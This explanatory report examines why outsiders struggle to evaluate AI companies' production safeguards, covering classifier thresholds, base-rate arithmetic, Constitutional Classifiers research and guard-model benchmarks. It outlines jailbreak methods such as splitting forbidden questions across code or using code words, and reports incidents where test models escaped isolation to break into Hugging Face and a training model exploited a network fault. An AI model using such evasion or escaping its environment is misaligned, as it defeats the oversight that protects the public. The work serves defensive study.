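# Why production AI safeguards are hard to study from outside the companies that run them

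## What production safeguards are and who holds the evidence about them

Production safeguards are the defences an AI company runs around a model while people are using it. They include classifiers, which are separate models that score a user's request or the main model's reply and block it if the score exceeds a set threshold. They also include monitors that search stored conversations for abuse, and the procedures staff follow to warn users, ban them and hear their appeals. The companies that train and sell the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are usually called frontier developers. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe their safeguards publicly in general terms, but the data others would need to check or improve those safeguards stays on the companies' own servers.

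### Defences inside the model and around it

A developer can put a defence inside the model or around it. To put it inside, the developer rewards the model during training for declining dangerous requests, building that tendency into its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Researchers call this model-level alignment. Classifiers and monitors work at the system level, checking traffic to and from the model without changing its weights.

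Trained refusals need no extra computing power, but changing them requires more training. They are stored in the model's weights, so a thief who copied the weights would get the refusals but not the classifiers. A classifier uses computing power on every request, but its owner can retrain it, tighten it or switch it off for one customer without changing the main model. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers defences against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, allows such exemptions after staff have vetted the customer by hand.

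One pre-release test examined the two layers separately. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, compares variants of an OpenAI model that shared the same underlying checkpoint but had different safeguards. With the system's biological classifiers off, an early variant rarely refused the requests in a benchmark on evading screening. Every variant with full production safeguards refused them. After SecureBio told OpenAI about the gap, the company supplied an updated variant that refused every request on the task. An ordinary customer trying the same requests on the protected product would have seen only refusals, and could not have known that one of the two layers was barely working on this task.

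Defences around the model matter more if safety training is shallow, meaning easy to undo or bypass. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) reports that safety training mainly changes the model's probabilities for the first few tokens, or word fragments, of a reply, so an attacker who alters those tokens can often recover the harmful answer. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) gathers later evidence that safety training is shallow. Further training on as few as ten adversarial examples can break a model's safety behaviour, and a single direction in its internal activations can control whether it refuses. An output classifier avoids these weaknesses because it scores the text itself, however the model produced it. Attackers can fool classifiers too, and better training methods might fix the shallowness found in current ones, though *Beyond Safe Data* still counts deep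 alignment as an open challenge.

Developers run both kinds of defence so that each layer can catch some of what the previous one missed, a principle security engineers call defence in depth. How they rank the layers depends on the danger. In a September 2026 safety overview of its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI called alignment "the primary lever" against misaligned behaviour, where the model does something its developer did not intend. It described monitoring as an additional layer, though one it thought worth adding to all tool-using traffic from outside customers despite the significant computing required. Anthropic relied on classifiers against determined misuse in 2025 because widely known jailbreaks (prompting tricks that get round a safeguard) could already defeat the trained refusals of most models.

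### One request, step by step

In a hypothetical case, a pharmacology student asks a chatbot how nerve agents act on an enzyme in the body. The answer is in textbooks, but the question resembles those that a chemical weapons classifier is meant to stop. The following description of how the question is handled combines public accounts from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose systems differ in detail.

Input classifiers score the question first. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company can run several classifiers at once, each built from a version of its own model, Claude, and each detecting one type of harm. A high score may lead the system to stop the reply, which Anthropic does in a narrow set of cases. The system may instead add instructions to the system prompt, the background text that sets the model's behaviour, to make the answer more cautious. This step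 records the scores, the classifier version and the threshold that turned the scores into a decision. Only the developer sees this record, while the student sees a block, an oddly careful answer, or nothing unusual.

If the request gets through, the model answers or refuses. The record is the conversation, which the student can read and the developer stores. Researchers can generate as many conversations as they can pay for, but they cannot read other people's.

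Output classifiers then score the reply as the model writes it, because an innocent-looking question can draw out a dangerous answer and attackers disguise their questions. If a score crosses the threshold, the system stops the reply. The developer's record now also contains these scores and the withheld text. Anyone judging whether the block was right would need that text, but the student does not get it.

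Offline review happens later, when nobody is waiting for an answer, so Anthropic can use classifiers too slow or too costly for live traffic. It also uses what it calls hierarchical summarisation, which condenses each interaction and then examines the summaries together, because some abuse, such as an automated influence campaign, shows only in the aggregate. People also review activity at this stage. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* explains that reviewers judge flagged activity in context because automated systems can miss intent or nuance, and that they may confirm a violation, escalate the case or dismiss it. The summaries, flags and reviewers' decisions from these steps are all internal. If a reviewer reads the student's question and dismisses the flag, that dismissal is good evidence of a classifier error, but it stays in the company's files.

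The last step is action against the account. For individual ChatGPT users, this is typically a warning or a blocked reply. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* says that bans for egregious behaviour occur in "a very limited set of circumstances". A banned user can appeal. The company keeps records of the sanction, the reason for it, and any appeal and its result. Users learn the outcome of their own case and sometimes the reasons, and the public sees totals at most.

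Under Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company can keep the inputs and outputs of a flagged consumer chat for up to two years and the chat's classification scores for up to seven. The same limits apply to flagged chats on its business plans. Anthropic normally removes a chat from its storage within 30 days if the user deletes it and no classifier flagged it. As a result, even the developer has better records of what its classifiers caught, rightly or wrongly, than of what they missed.

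### Four groups of missing evidence

What outsiders lack falls into four groups: the classifiers and their thresholds, usage data, enforcement records, and the written policies that define a violation.

To assess a classifier as a safeguard, outside researchers also need to know its threshold. The classifier returns a number, and the company decides how high that number must be before anything happens. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests, such as those from students. Anthropic disclosed in 2025 that its production classifiers were smaller than the ones it had put through large-scale red-teaming (testing by people who try to make a system fail) and had a lower target false positive rate (the share of harmless requests that a classifier wrongly flags), but it did not give the target. Public tools do not supply the missing information. OpenAI offers outside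 developers a moderation tool, but in its 2024 report under the EU's Digital Services Act it wrote that it applies "a specially trained version" of that tool to shared ChatGPT conversations and other surfaces. Published values would also go out of date. Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, an older, undated document, already mentions "rules and thresholds that we continually refine".

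Usage data are the records of what people ask and what the model answers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) lists user interaction logs among the data that only the companies can access, alongside safety incident reports, fine-tuning data and internal evaluation metrics. It concludes that this imbalance makes independent verification of safety claims nearly impossible, though outsiders can still probe products and run their own experiments. Usage data matter as much for improving a safeguard as for checking it. According to Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments*, the company regularly revises its policy and its detection methods, including classifiers, based on how people use its models. Outside researchers have no such data for tuning their own classifiers.

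Enforcement records show what happened after a flag. Anthropic publishes more of this data than OpenAI does. For January to June 2026 it reports 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 bans overturned on appeal. About one appeal in ten succeeded, but that can't be taken as the error rate for all bans, because appeals came to only 3.5% of bans and nobody outside the company knows whether the people who appealed were more or less likely than the rest to be innocent. The total also includes bans for breaking Anthropic's terms of service or its rules on supported regions, as well as bans for harmful requests. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* describes the possible sanctions and the appeals process but gives no counts.

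The written policies are only partly public. Both companies post their rules, but the classifiers do not enforce exactly those rules. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, a block does not by itself mean that the user broke the rules, because real-time safeguards in some fields also stop legitimate work. Users in those fields can apply for adjusted access. The pharmacology student might therefore trip a classifier without violating anything. Anthropic works out what its weapons classifiers should stop from threat models that it describes as "internal only". The wording of a policy can affect what a classifier flags. For example, gpt-oss-safeguard, a family of open models that OpenAI released in October 2025, classifies content against whatever written policy the user supplies, and it may well flag different conversations in the same set under two different policies. Without the policy text, a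 researcher who disagrees with a production classifier's decision cannot tell whether the classifier made a mistake or applied a rule that the researcher has never read.

Companies have reasons for withholding much of this. Anthropic says the unredacted version of its 2025 report contains proprietary material, preliminary analyses, and information that could help attackers. An attacker could use a published threshold to work out how far to disguise a request, and user logs contain private conversations. These reasons are stronger for raw material than for summary figures, such as the share of flags that reviewers dismiss.

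### Why real traffic matters: a worked example

Usage data matter so much because of the base rate, the share of traffic that is harmful. In an example with invented figures, a chatbot handles 10 million conversations a day, and 1 in 100,000 is an attempt at misuse. A classifier catches 95% of the attempts and has a false positive rate of 0.1%.

If 100 of a service's 10 million daily conversations contain harmful requests, a classifier that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless conversations raises about 10,095 alarms a day. Only 95 of those alarms are real, so the classifier's precision, the share of alarms that are real, is 0.94%. On a typical test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, the same classifier would flag 950 harmful requests and, on average, one harmless one, for a precision of 99.9%.

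| Invented case | Harmful | Harmless | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily traffic, 1 in 100,000 harmful | 100 | 9,999,900 | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.94% |
| Daily traffic, 1 in 1,000 harmful | 10,000 | 9,990,000 | 9,500 | 9,990 | 49% |
| Balanced test set | 1,000 | 1,000 | 950 | 1 | 99.9% |

The classifier is the same in all three rows, and only the mix of requests changes. An outsider who knew its exact error rates, but not whether misuse made up one conversation in a thousand or one in a hundred thousand, could not tell whether half its alarms were real or fewer than one in a hundred.

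Small test sets also cannot measure a low false positive rate. A classifier that wrongly flags 0.3% of harmless requests would have about a one in twenty chance of raising no false alarms on 1,000 of them, yet on this traffic it would raise 30,000 a day. For half the alarms to be real at the lower base rate, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000. Measuring a rate that low takes at least hundreds of thousands of harmless conversations of the kind real users have, including homework questions about nerve agents.

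Whether 10,000 false alarms a day is tolerable depends on what follows an alarm. If an alarm only blocks a reply, one harmless conversation in a thousand fails, and many users would never notice, but if it closes an account, the same classifier is unusable. A company can also pass its alarms to a second check. If that check were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were entirely independent, about 90 true alarms and 10 false ones would remain each day. But a question that confuses one classifier may well confuse the next, and measuring how often that happens requires access to the traffic.

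OpenAI warned that the results of its safety tests for ChatGPT Images 2.0, which used prompts designed to provoke violations, were "not representative of how often such prompts arise in production traffic". OpenAI's (2026) model card for a classifier of child sexual abuse images reports offline and online evaluations separately and has a section on understanding precision in the online results. In early tests with partner companies, that classifier flagged 48% fewer images than its comparison while catching the same number of abusive ones, and a flagged image was twice as likely to be abusive, according to Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026). The second figure follows from the first, since catching the same number of abusive images with about half the flags roughly doubles precision. Neither figure shows the classifier's actual precision, which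 could be 2% against 1% for the comparison, or 80% against 40%.

Without real traffic, an outsider cannot tell whether a classifier is usable, however well it scores on a public test. The developer can count the classifier's alarms, sample them and see what its reviewers decided, while an outsider can only send requests and see the responses. Even those requests are restricted. Anthropic forbids bypassing its guardrails without prior authorisation, and under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) users who circumvent safeguards can lose access. The research problem is how much anyone can learn about these defences from outside, and which records a developer would have to share, and with whom, for outsiders to learn more.

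## What developers report about their own safeguards

The fullest public accounts of production safeguards come from the companies that run them. Anthropic's researchers have published two papers on one family of classifiers, and the company has also described a classifier for nuclear weapons questions. OpenAI published an outline of its safeguards in November 2026. All of these accounts describe systems that ran on live traffic.

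### From written rules to a classifier

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Constitutional Classifiers* how Anthropic turns a constitution, a list of plain-English rules about forbidden and permitted content, into a classifier. The example they publish is about chemical weapons. It forbids content on acquiring, producing, formulating and delivering the most tightly controlled chemical agents. It permits content on topics ranging from household cleaning products to school laboratory safety, and also on unrelated crimes such as making a fake ID, because this classifier is meant to block only chemical weapons content.

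A helpful-only model, meaning one not trained to refuse harmful requests, then writes the training data, which consists of questions on every topic in the list and both harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes accidental refusals. The researchers make more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, so that the classifier learns to recognise disguised requests. They also add ordinary harmless text collected from outside contractors, not from Claude's users.

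Finally, the researchers fine-tune Claude models on the labelled examples, one as an input classifier and one as an output classifier. After each token of a reply, the output classifier estimates the probability that the finished reply will be harmful, and the system cuts the reply off once the estimate passes a threshold. The researchers checked 10,000 replies to jailbreak prompts, and in 1.17% of attempts the system failed to stop harmful information in time.

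In one comparison, adding the training data that came from the permitted half of the list improved the classifiers' robustness by more than 40%. This is probably because a classifier that confuses school chemistry with weapons chemistry needs a high threshold to keep false alarms within the developer's limit, and a high threshold misses more jailbreaks. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within set limits on false alarms. One limit was 0.5 percentage points of extra refusals on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT logs.

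### Robust in one version, usable in another

Most of the red-teaming in the 2025 paper tested a prototype. Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne, which runs bug-bounty programmes, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets round the safeguards on nearly every question in a field. Participants tried to extract answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, so the paper's summary gives the total as "over 3,000" hours. None of the 113 submitted reports drew out answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

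The prototype also refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a usable product. The researchers therefore built a cheaper version that covered only chemical weapons and tested it with automated attacks. It blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds not in its training data, compared with 14% for the same Claude model without classifiers. On 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude.ai, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, and it added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The low refusal rate therefore comes from a version that had not been through the thousands of hours of human attacks made on the prototype.

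Chemical weapons classifiers did worse in a later public challenge than in the first. In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic counts 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four of whom went on to answer all eight. Each of the four needed an estimated 33 hours or more. These classifiers make a universal jailbreak harder and slower to find, but a skilled and patient attacker can still find one.

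The 0.38-point increase amounts to about 19 conversations out of 5,000, so from sampling error alone the true increase could be anywhere between about 0.2 and 0.6 points. It is also an average over all users, most of whom never mention chemistry. On 1,000 WildChat conversations about chemistry, the classifiers blocked a further 3.4% beyond what the model itself refused. They wrongly flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. The pharmacology student with a question about nerve agents is one of the users who ask about chemistry, so the refusal rate for the whole service is a poor guide to how often such a student will be refused.

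One apparent success in the red-teaming came from a fault in the software around the classifiers, not from their judgement. The fault let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a reply. An outsider who rebuilt the classifier perfectly from the paper would not have found the fault.

### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) begins with attacks that beat the earlier design. Some attackers scattered a forbidden question across harmless-looking computer code and told the model to reassemble it. Others had the model reply in code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents. An output classifier that scores the reply without the prompt is unlikely to catch this.

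The researchers responded with an exchange classifier, which scores the reply together with the prompt that led to it. It was more robust but used 50% more compute than the pair of classifiers it replaced. To reduce compute, they arranged the checks as a cascade, in which a check that needs little compute scores every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a check that needs more. In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the main model already computes as it writes. The researchers trained it on scores averaged over 16 tokens at a time, so that one odd word does not trigger it. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines the two scores, weighting the probe 0.55 and the classifier 0.45.

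Combining two checks helps only if they make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores agreed less with an external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores agreed with each other. They used red-teaming conversations, so the result does not show whether the probe and classifier would also make different mistakes on ordinary requests, such as homework questions.

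| System | Computing cost (earlier pair = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks found | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier pair of classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system cuts computation about 40-fold compared with the exchange classifier and 29-fold compared with the earlier pair. The researchers compare its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but the drop is much smaller against their own rebuilt version of the earlier design, which had a rate of 0.073%. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

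The robustness ranking is based on very few high-risk jailbreaks, meaning those that answered more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. If the final system had been exactly as easy to break as the earlier pair, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 such jailbreaks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Anthropic had also replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards before the later campaigns. The better evidence is that about 1,700 hours of paid attacks on the final system produced no strategy that worked on all eight questions. However, bounty hunters had found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade either, and expert red-teamers outside the programme then found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. Government institutes in Britain and the United States also tested versions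 of the system.

The 0.05% flag rate comes from a month of shadow deployment, in which a new system scores live traffic alongside the one in use. The rate includes both correct and incorrect flags. On the hypothetical service with 10 million conversations a day, it would mean 5,000 flags a day, which is possible at either base rate. At the lower one, 100 harmful conversations a day, at most 2% of the flags could be correct. At the higher one, 10,000 a day, the system would have to be missing at least half of the harmful conversations.

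### A classifier for nuclear questions

Anthropic built its nuclear classifier with help from the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the country's nuclear weapons. NNSA knows what a dangerous question looks like but has to keep much of that knowledge classified, while Anthropic has the conversations but has to protect its users' data. Anthropic reports that, after a year of red-teaming Claude, NNSA staff drew up a list of warning signs they could legally share, and the company built the classifier from it. Anthropic then generated test prompts, some worrying and some harmless, and NNSA checked that the classifier's scores matched the right labels. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons*, there were more than 300 of these prompts.

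In a test on 300 prompts, Anthropic's nuclear classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones and was right on 96.2% overall. Its only errors were the 5.2% of harmful prompts it missed, and these made up 3.8% of all prompts, so about 73% of the prompts were harmful (0.038 / 0.052 ≈ 0.73). That leaves only about 80 harmless prompts. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.5% of harmless nuclear questions would still have about a one in seventeen chance of flagging none of those 80. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), Anthropic used synthetic prompts both to train and to test the classifier. Performance on material so close to the training data tends to look better than performance elsewhere.

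Anthropic took the lack of false positives in testing as a sign that the classifier would not flag legitimate educational, medical and research discussions. In live traffic, however, it wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about the news when events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the headlines. Hierarchical summarisation, which reviews many flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless.

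Anthropic's example of the classifier's success on live traffic is that it caught the company's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. This was a fair blind test, but the red-teamers were writing deliberately alarming prompts. Anthropic calls the classifier's real-world performance good and says the classifier monitors "a percentage" of Claude traffic. It does not report the percentage, the number of flags, or the share of flags that its reviewers upheld.

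### OpenAI's outline

OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November 2026. That July, models in one of its security tests had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The document therefore covers the whole path from training to release, with customer-facing safeguards as one part.

The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes the safeguards OpenAI has disclosed. The company uses four layers: alignment training, limits on what a model can reach, classifiers that block dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring with people ready to step in. During training it relies mostly on isolation and monitoring, and after release mostly on alignment, classifiers and later investigation. Its own staff use new models behind the same cyber and biology classifiers as the public. After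 release, AI agents and human reviewers search for users trying to misuse or copy the model, and they can combine evidence from several accounts. OpenAI also reserves some abilities for vetted users, through a programme for cyber defenders called Daybreak and a life-sciences model called Rosalind. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), monitoring now covers most internal and external use and all internal use involving tools.

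The most exact figures concern OpenAI's research systems. The company can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a network fault to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring caught this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the work. Outsiders can use timings like these to distinguish fast detection from slow response. 日本時事新聞 reports the purpose of the classifiers that customers encounter and where OpenAI uses them, but gives no error rates.

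Cunningham and colleagues, who work for a competitor, quote OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5, which describes two classifiers. A fast one decides whether a conversation concerns biology, and a second, which uses more compute, examines the conversations that do. Anthropic's probe looks for harmful exchanges from the start. Because a topic filter has to pass on every conversation about biology, including those with students, the accuracy of OpenAI's system depends largely on the second classifier, which outsiders know even less about.

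### What a reader could check

| Account | A reader could reproduce | A reader must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | The training recipe with another model, the chemical weapons rules, false alarm tests on public questions | Anthropic's training data and final thresholds, the 5,000 sampled conversations |
| Cunningham and colleagues | The exchange design, the probe's training method, calibration on WildChat | The 0.05% flag rate, the jailbreak transcripts, how many flags were right, how many attacks got through unnoticed |
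| Anthropic on nuclear questions | The arithmetic on the published test results | The warning signs, the test prompts, everything about live traffic |
| OpenAI | The general arrangement of layers | Classifier versions, thresholds, error rates, the results of account investigations |

Outsiders cannot reproduce a result on a public test set if the classifier is private. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its release-candidate classifiers blocked 64.6% of the prompts or replies from WMDP, a public set of questions on hazardous knowledge. Only Anthropic can run that version of the classifiers. The company did not aim for 100%, because WMDP's makers left out the most dangerous material, so outsiders also cannot interpret the score without Anthropic's private threat models.

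Safeguards also change quickly. In a test of how fast it could respond to new jailbreaks, Anthropic trained a new classifier on variations of attacks that red-teamers had already used. Training took 30 to 40 minutes, plus an hour or two of evaluation. The new classifier cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%, but raised the false positive rate on hard biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Putting a new classifier into production can take days longer, but once it is there, earlier outside measurements of both rates would be out of date.

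### Which secrets the reasons justify

The fear of helping attackers is strongest for the classifier's weights. Someone with a copy could privately test thousands of disguised requests without risking an account. The threshold matters most in combination with the weights, because customers never see their scores. Anthropic has already judged much of the design safe to release. It described the architecture to its red-teamers, and its researchers have published how they combine scores and which kinds of attack beat their earlier system. An overall error rate would help attackers less than any of this. If Anthropic announced that its reviewers had dismissed 90% of last month's flags, nobody would learn how to write a better jailbreak. Miss rates by topic are more sensitive, because they would show attackers which subject has the weakest protection.

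The same distinction applies to enforcement records and written policies. Publishing the signals that lead to a ban would help people avoid one, but publishing the total number of bans would not. A full list of the steps towards a weapon is dangerous, but the published chemical weapons rules name the categories without giving recipes. A developer could do the same for biology and leave out the specific agents and methods.

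Privacy is a reason to withhold users' conversations, whether they appear in usage data or in the file on a banned account. It is no reason to withhold thresholds or written rules, and little reason to withhold training data of the kind Sharma and colleagues describe, which came from models and paid contractors. Companies can also report totals without identifying anyone. Where privacy does apply, it limits research. Anthropic tested the nuclear classifier on invented prompts to protect its users, according to FedScoop, but those tests did not prepare the classifier for a week of alarming news.

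Trade secrecy is a good reason to keep weights, training data and cost-saving methods private, since a rival could use them directly. It may also cover detailed usage data, which would show competitors who the customers are and what they want. It is much harder to see what a rival could build from a false positive rate. Anthropic has published its general method and promised to share its nuclear approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. If only one company publishes its failures, it looks worse than competitors that publish nothing, but this is a better reason for every developer to report the same figures than for none to report them.

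Anthropic does not list legal exposure among its reasons for redacting its 2025 report, but legal exposure would affect the records that its stated reasons cover least. A company that counts the weapons questions its classifiers missed creates a document that a victim's lawyer could request. This is an inference about incentives, and OpenAI's practice is partial evidence against it. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's disclosure policy lets any employee nominate an incident for publication, has an internal safety group settle disagreements, and calls for investigating safeguard failures even when they did no harm. However, the published cases that the outlet cites involve models in training, not customers who got dangerous help past a classifier.

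Companies may leave out some figures because they don't have them. To count missed cases, reviewers have to find harmful conversations that no classifier flagged, and if one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, they will read 100,000 on average to find one. It takes less work to run a slower, stronger classifier over stored traffic, as Anthropic already does in its offline monitoring, and count what it catches that the live classifier missed. This count would be a minimum, because it leaves out whatever both classifiers miss. But a company could publish it, along with the method, without revealing any conversations, thresholds or training examples.

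## Experiments on copies built from open parts

Researchers who cannot run a company's classifiers can build a similar system from a model and classifiers that anyone can download, using an arrangement that a developer has described. They can then see every score, choose every threshold, and swap one part while keeping the rest. They can also attack the system thousands of times without losing an account. The value of the results depends on how closely this system resembles the company's.

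### The FAR.AI pipeline

The main example is *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit research group FAR.AI, with co-authors at the UK AI Security Institute. The institute, a government body, funded the work. The researchers built an open pipeline that they say was inspired by Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers.

An input classifier gives the user's query, q, a score f_q(q) between 0 and 1. The guarded model, m, writes a reply, m(q), and an output classifier gives that reply a score f_r(m(q)) on the same scale. The classifiers have separate thresholds, t_q and t_r. The user receives the reply only if

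f_q(q) < t_q and f_r(m(q)) < t_r

and otherwise receives an empty message. Either classifier can block alone, so the pipeline catches whatever either one catches, but it also makes the false alarms of both.

The guarded model was Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. McKenzie and colleagues used only classifiers smaller than that, since a company would want to limit cost and delay. To compare classifiers fairly, they set the two thresholds in each pipeline so that it refused 15% of 4,000 harmless queries, with the two classifiers refusing shares as nearly equal as possible. Some of these queries came from a collection of harmless requests that models often refuse by mistake, so the same settings would probably refuse fewer than 15% of ordinary conversations.

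They then tried three published attack methods on two sets of harmful requests. StrongREJECT has 313 requests on topics from illegal goods to disinformation, and ClearHarm has weapons requests with no innocent use. An attack counted as a success only if a separate judge model gave the reply top marks for both specificity and convincingness. The table gives the share of requests on which the most effective method succeeded at least once in 40 tries.

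| Classifier around Qwen3-14B | StrongREJECT | ClearHarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 99% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 57% | 84% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 47% | 77% |
| WildGuard | 41% | 64% |
| ShieldGemma | 24% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted with examples | 33% | 1% |
| Gemma 2, prompted with examples | 12% | 0% |

The first four classifiers are guard models, which are open-weight classifiers for harmful content. The last two are general chat models that McKenzie and colleagues turned into classifiers by prompting them to answer whether a text gives dangerous information, with two worked examples, one dangerous and one safe. The score is the probability the model assigns to "yes" rather than "no". Gemma 2 did better than ShieldGemma, even though Google fine-tuned ShieldGemma from the same base model for this kind of work.

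The prompt may explain part of the result. It instructs the model to ignore any claimed purpose and judge only whether the information would help someone cause harm, which is close to what ClearHarm tests. ShieldGemma, by contrast, learned its categories in training. The comparison therefore measures both how well each classifier's rules fit the test and how well it understands the text.

An attack designed for layered defences still defeated the best of these pipelines, including when the researchers swapped in other guarded models.

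### Are specialised guard models worth having?

Independent comparisons have given different answers to this question. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) tested five specialised systems against general models in early 2025. The general models were told to answer 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one. The test, BELLS, has 990 plain prompts, a third of them harmful, and more than 5,000 disguised ones. GPT-4 caught about 87% of harmful prompts, plain or disguised, and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless ones. LLM Guard, an open-source detector, caught about 80% of the disguised prompts but missed every plain harmful prompt in nine of eleven categories of harm, apparently because it recognises the style of a jailbreak and not the harm in a request.

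GPT-4 had some advantage because it had helped label the test prompts. LLM Guard specialises in jailbreaks, but the researchers also tested it on plain requests because real misuse includes both. It missed almost every plain request but still scored 0.70 overall, against GPT-4's 0.93, because half of the score depends on avoiding false alarms.

A year later, Mariaccia and two coauthors revised the conclusion in *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026). They compared 33 systems from 17 developers on detection, false alarms, speed and cost, and judged dedicated jailbreak detectors only on the task they were built for. On plain harmful requests, the best guard models matched the best general ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B caught 94.9% and took 0.19 seconds per prompt, while the general model gpt-oss-120b caught 93.5% and took 0.72 seconds.

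The older pattern held for disguised requests. When Waibl and colleagues put harmless requests into jailbreak wrappers, the typical specialised detector flagged 50.4% of them and the typical general model flagged 14.2%. Lakera Guard, a commercial detector, caught 95.3% of the jailbreaks but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless requests in wrappers. Whether those flags are errors depends on the operator's policy, since a company might choose to block anyone who uses a jailbreak, whatever they ask for.

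Newer or larger general models mostly raised fewer false alarms without catching more attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged 14.4% of harmless prompts, compared with 25.6% for Sonnet 4.5, but the two caught almost the same share of jailbreaks. Fewer false alarms can still improve security by letting a company lower its threshold for flagging prompts.

Specialised classifiers also remain attractive because they cost less to run. *Omni-UBench* (2026) compared classifiers that handle several media, and two of the top three were general models with no safety fine-tuning. The leader, with 311 billion parameters, scored 91.9. OmniGuard, a guard model with 7 billion, scored 86.0, though it was worse at catching harmful content than one would expect from that overall score.

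These tests leave out much of what makes production hard. Waibl and colleagues used only clearly harmful or clearly harmless prompts for their content tests, which excludes ambiguous ones such as a pharmacology student's question about nerve agents. They also had only 300 harmless prompts, too few to measure the low false positive rates that a production classifier needs.

### Scores that depend on the test

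*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, which later led the BELLS-O test, was right on 91.0% of the public prompts and 33.8% of the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by only 6.5 percentage points between the two sets.

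Young suspects that the guard models had seen the public prompts in training. This is plausible, but the two sets also differ in other ways. About 46% of the public prompts are harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones, so a classifier that lets most prompts through scores much higher on the public set. Many of the new prompts also present a harmful request as research or business, which is harder to judge than an open request for a weapon. *GuardNet* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a detector scored perfectly on a test that overlapped with public data and zero on 200 prompts from another collection. However, the paper presents a rival detector, and the second collection may have tested a skill that the detector that scored zero never had.

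Even with a released guard model's weights, outsiders often cannot tell whether it memorised test prompts. *TRACE* (2026) reports that Google trained ShieldGemma on 10,500 examples, some of them in-house, and that Meta trained Llama Guard 4 on in-house data of undisclosed size. Without Meta's training set, nobody outside the company can check whether it contains a given test prompt.

Commercial moderation services, which outsiders can query but not download, have the same problem. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five of them in 2024 with over five million queries based on four collections of hateful and harmless text. Amazon's service wrongly flagged 7.5% of the harmless texts in a collection of long online comments and 44.2% in a collection of short posts. The rate for OpenAI's service ranged from 5.6% to 41.1%. Part of the spread arises because the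 collections and the services define hate speech differently.

Some services also limit what a tester can measure. According to *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), Google's Model Armor returns a whole number from 0 to 3, so a user can set a threshold in only three places, while OpenAI's moderation service returns a continuous score. *Poly-Guard* (2025) compared 19 guard models and services but left out measures that need a score, because many of the commercial services do not return one. The researchers could therefore compare each service only at the setting they had chosen, not across all possible trade-offs between misses and false alarms.

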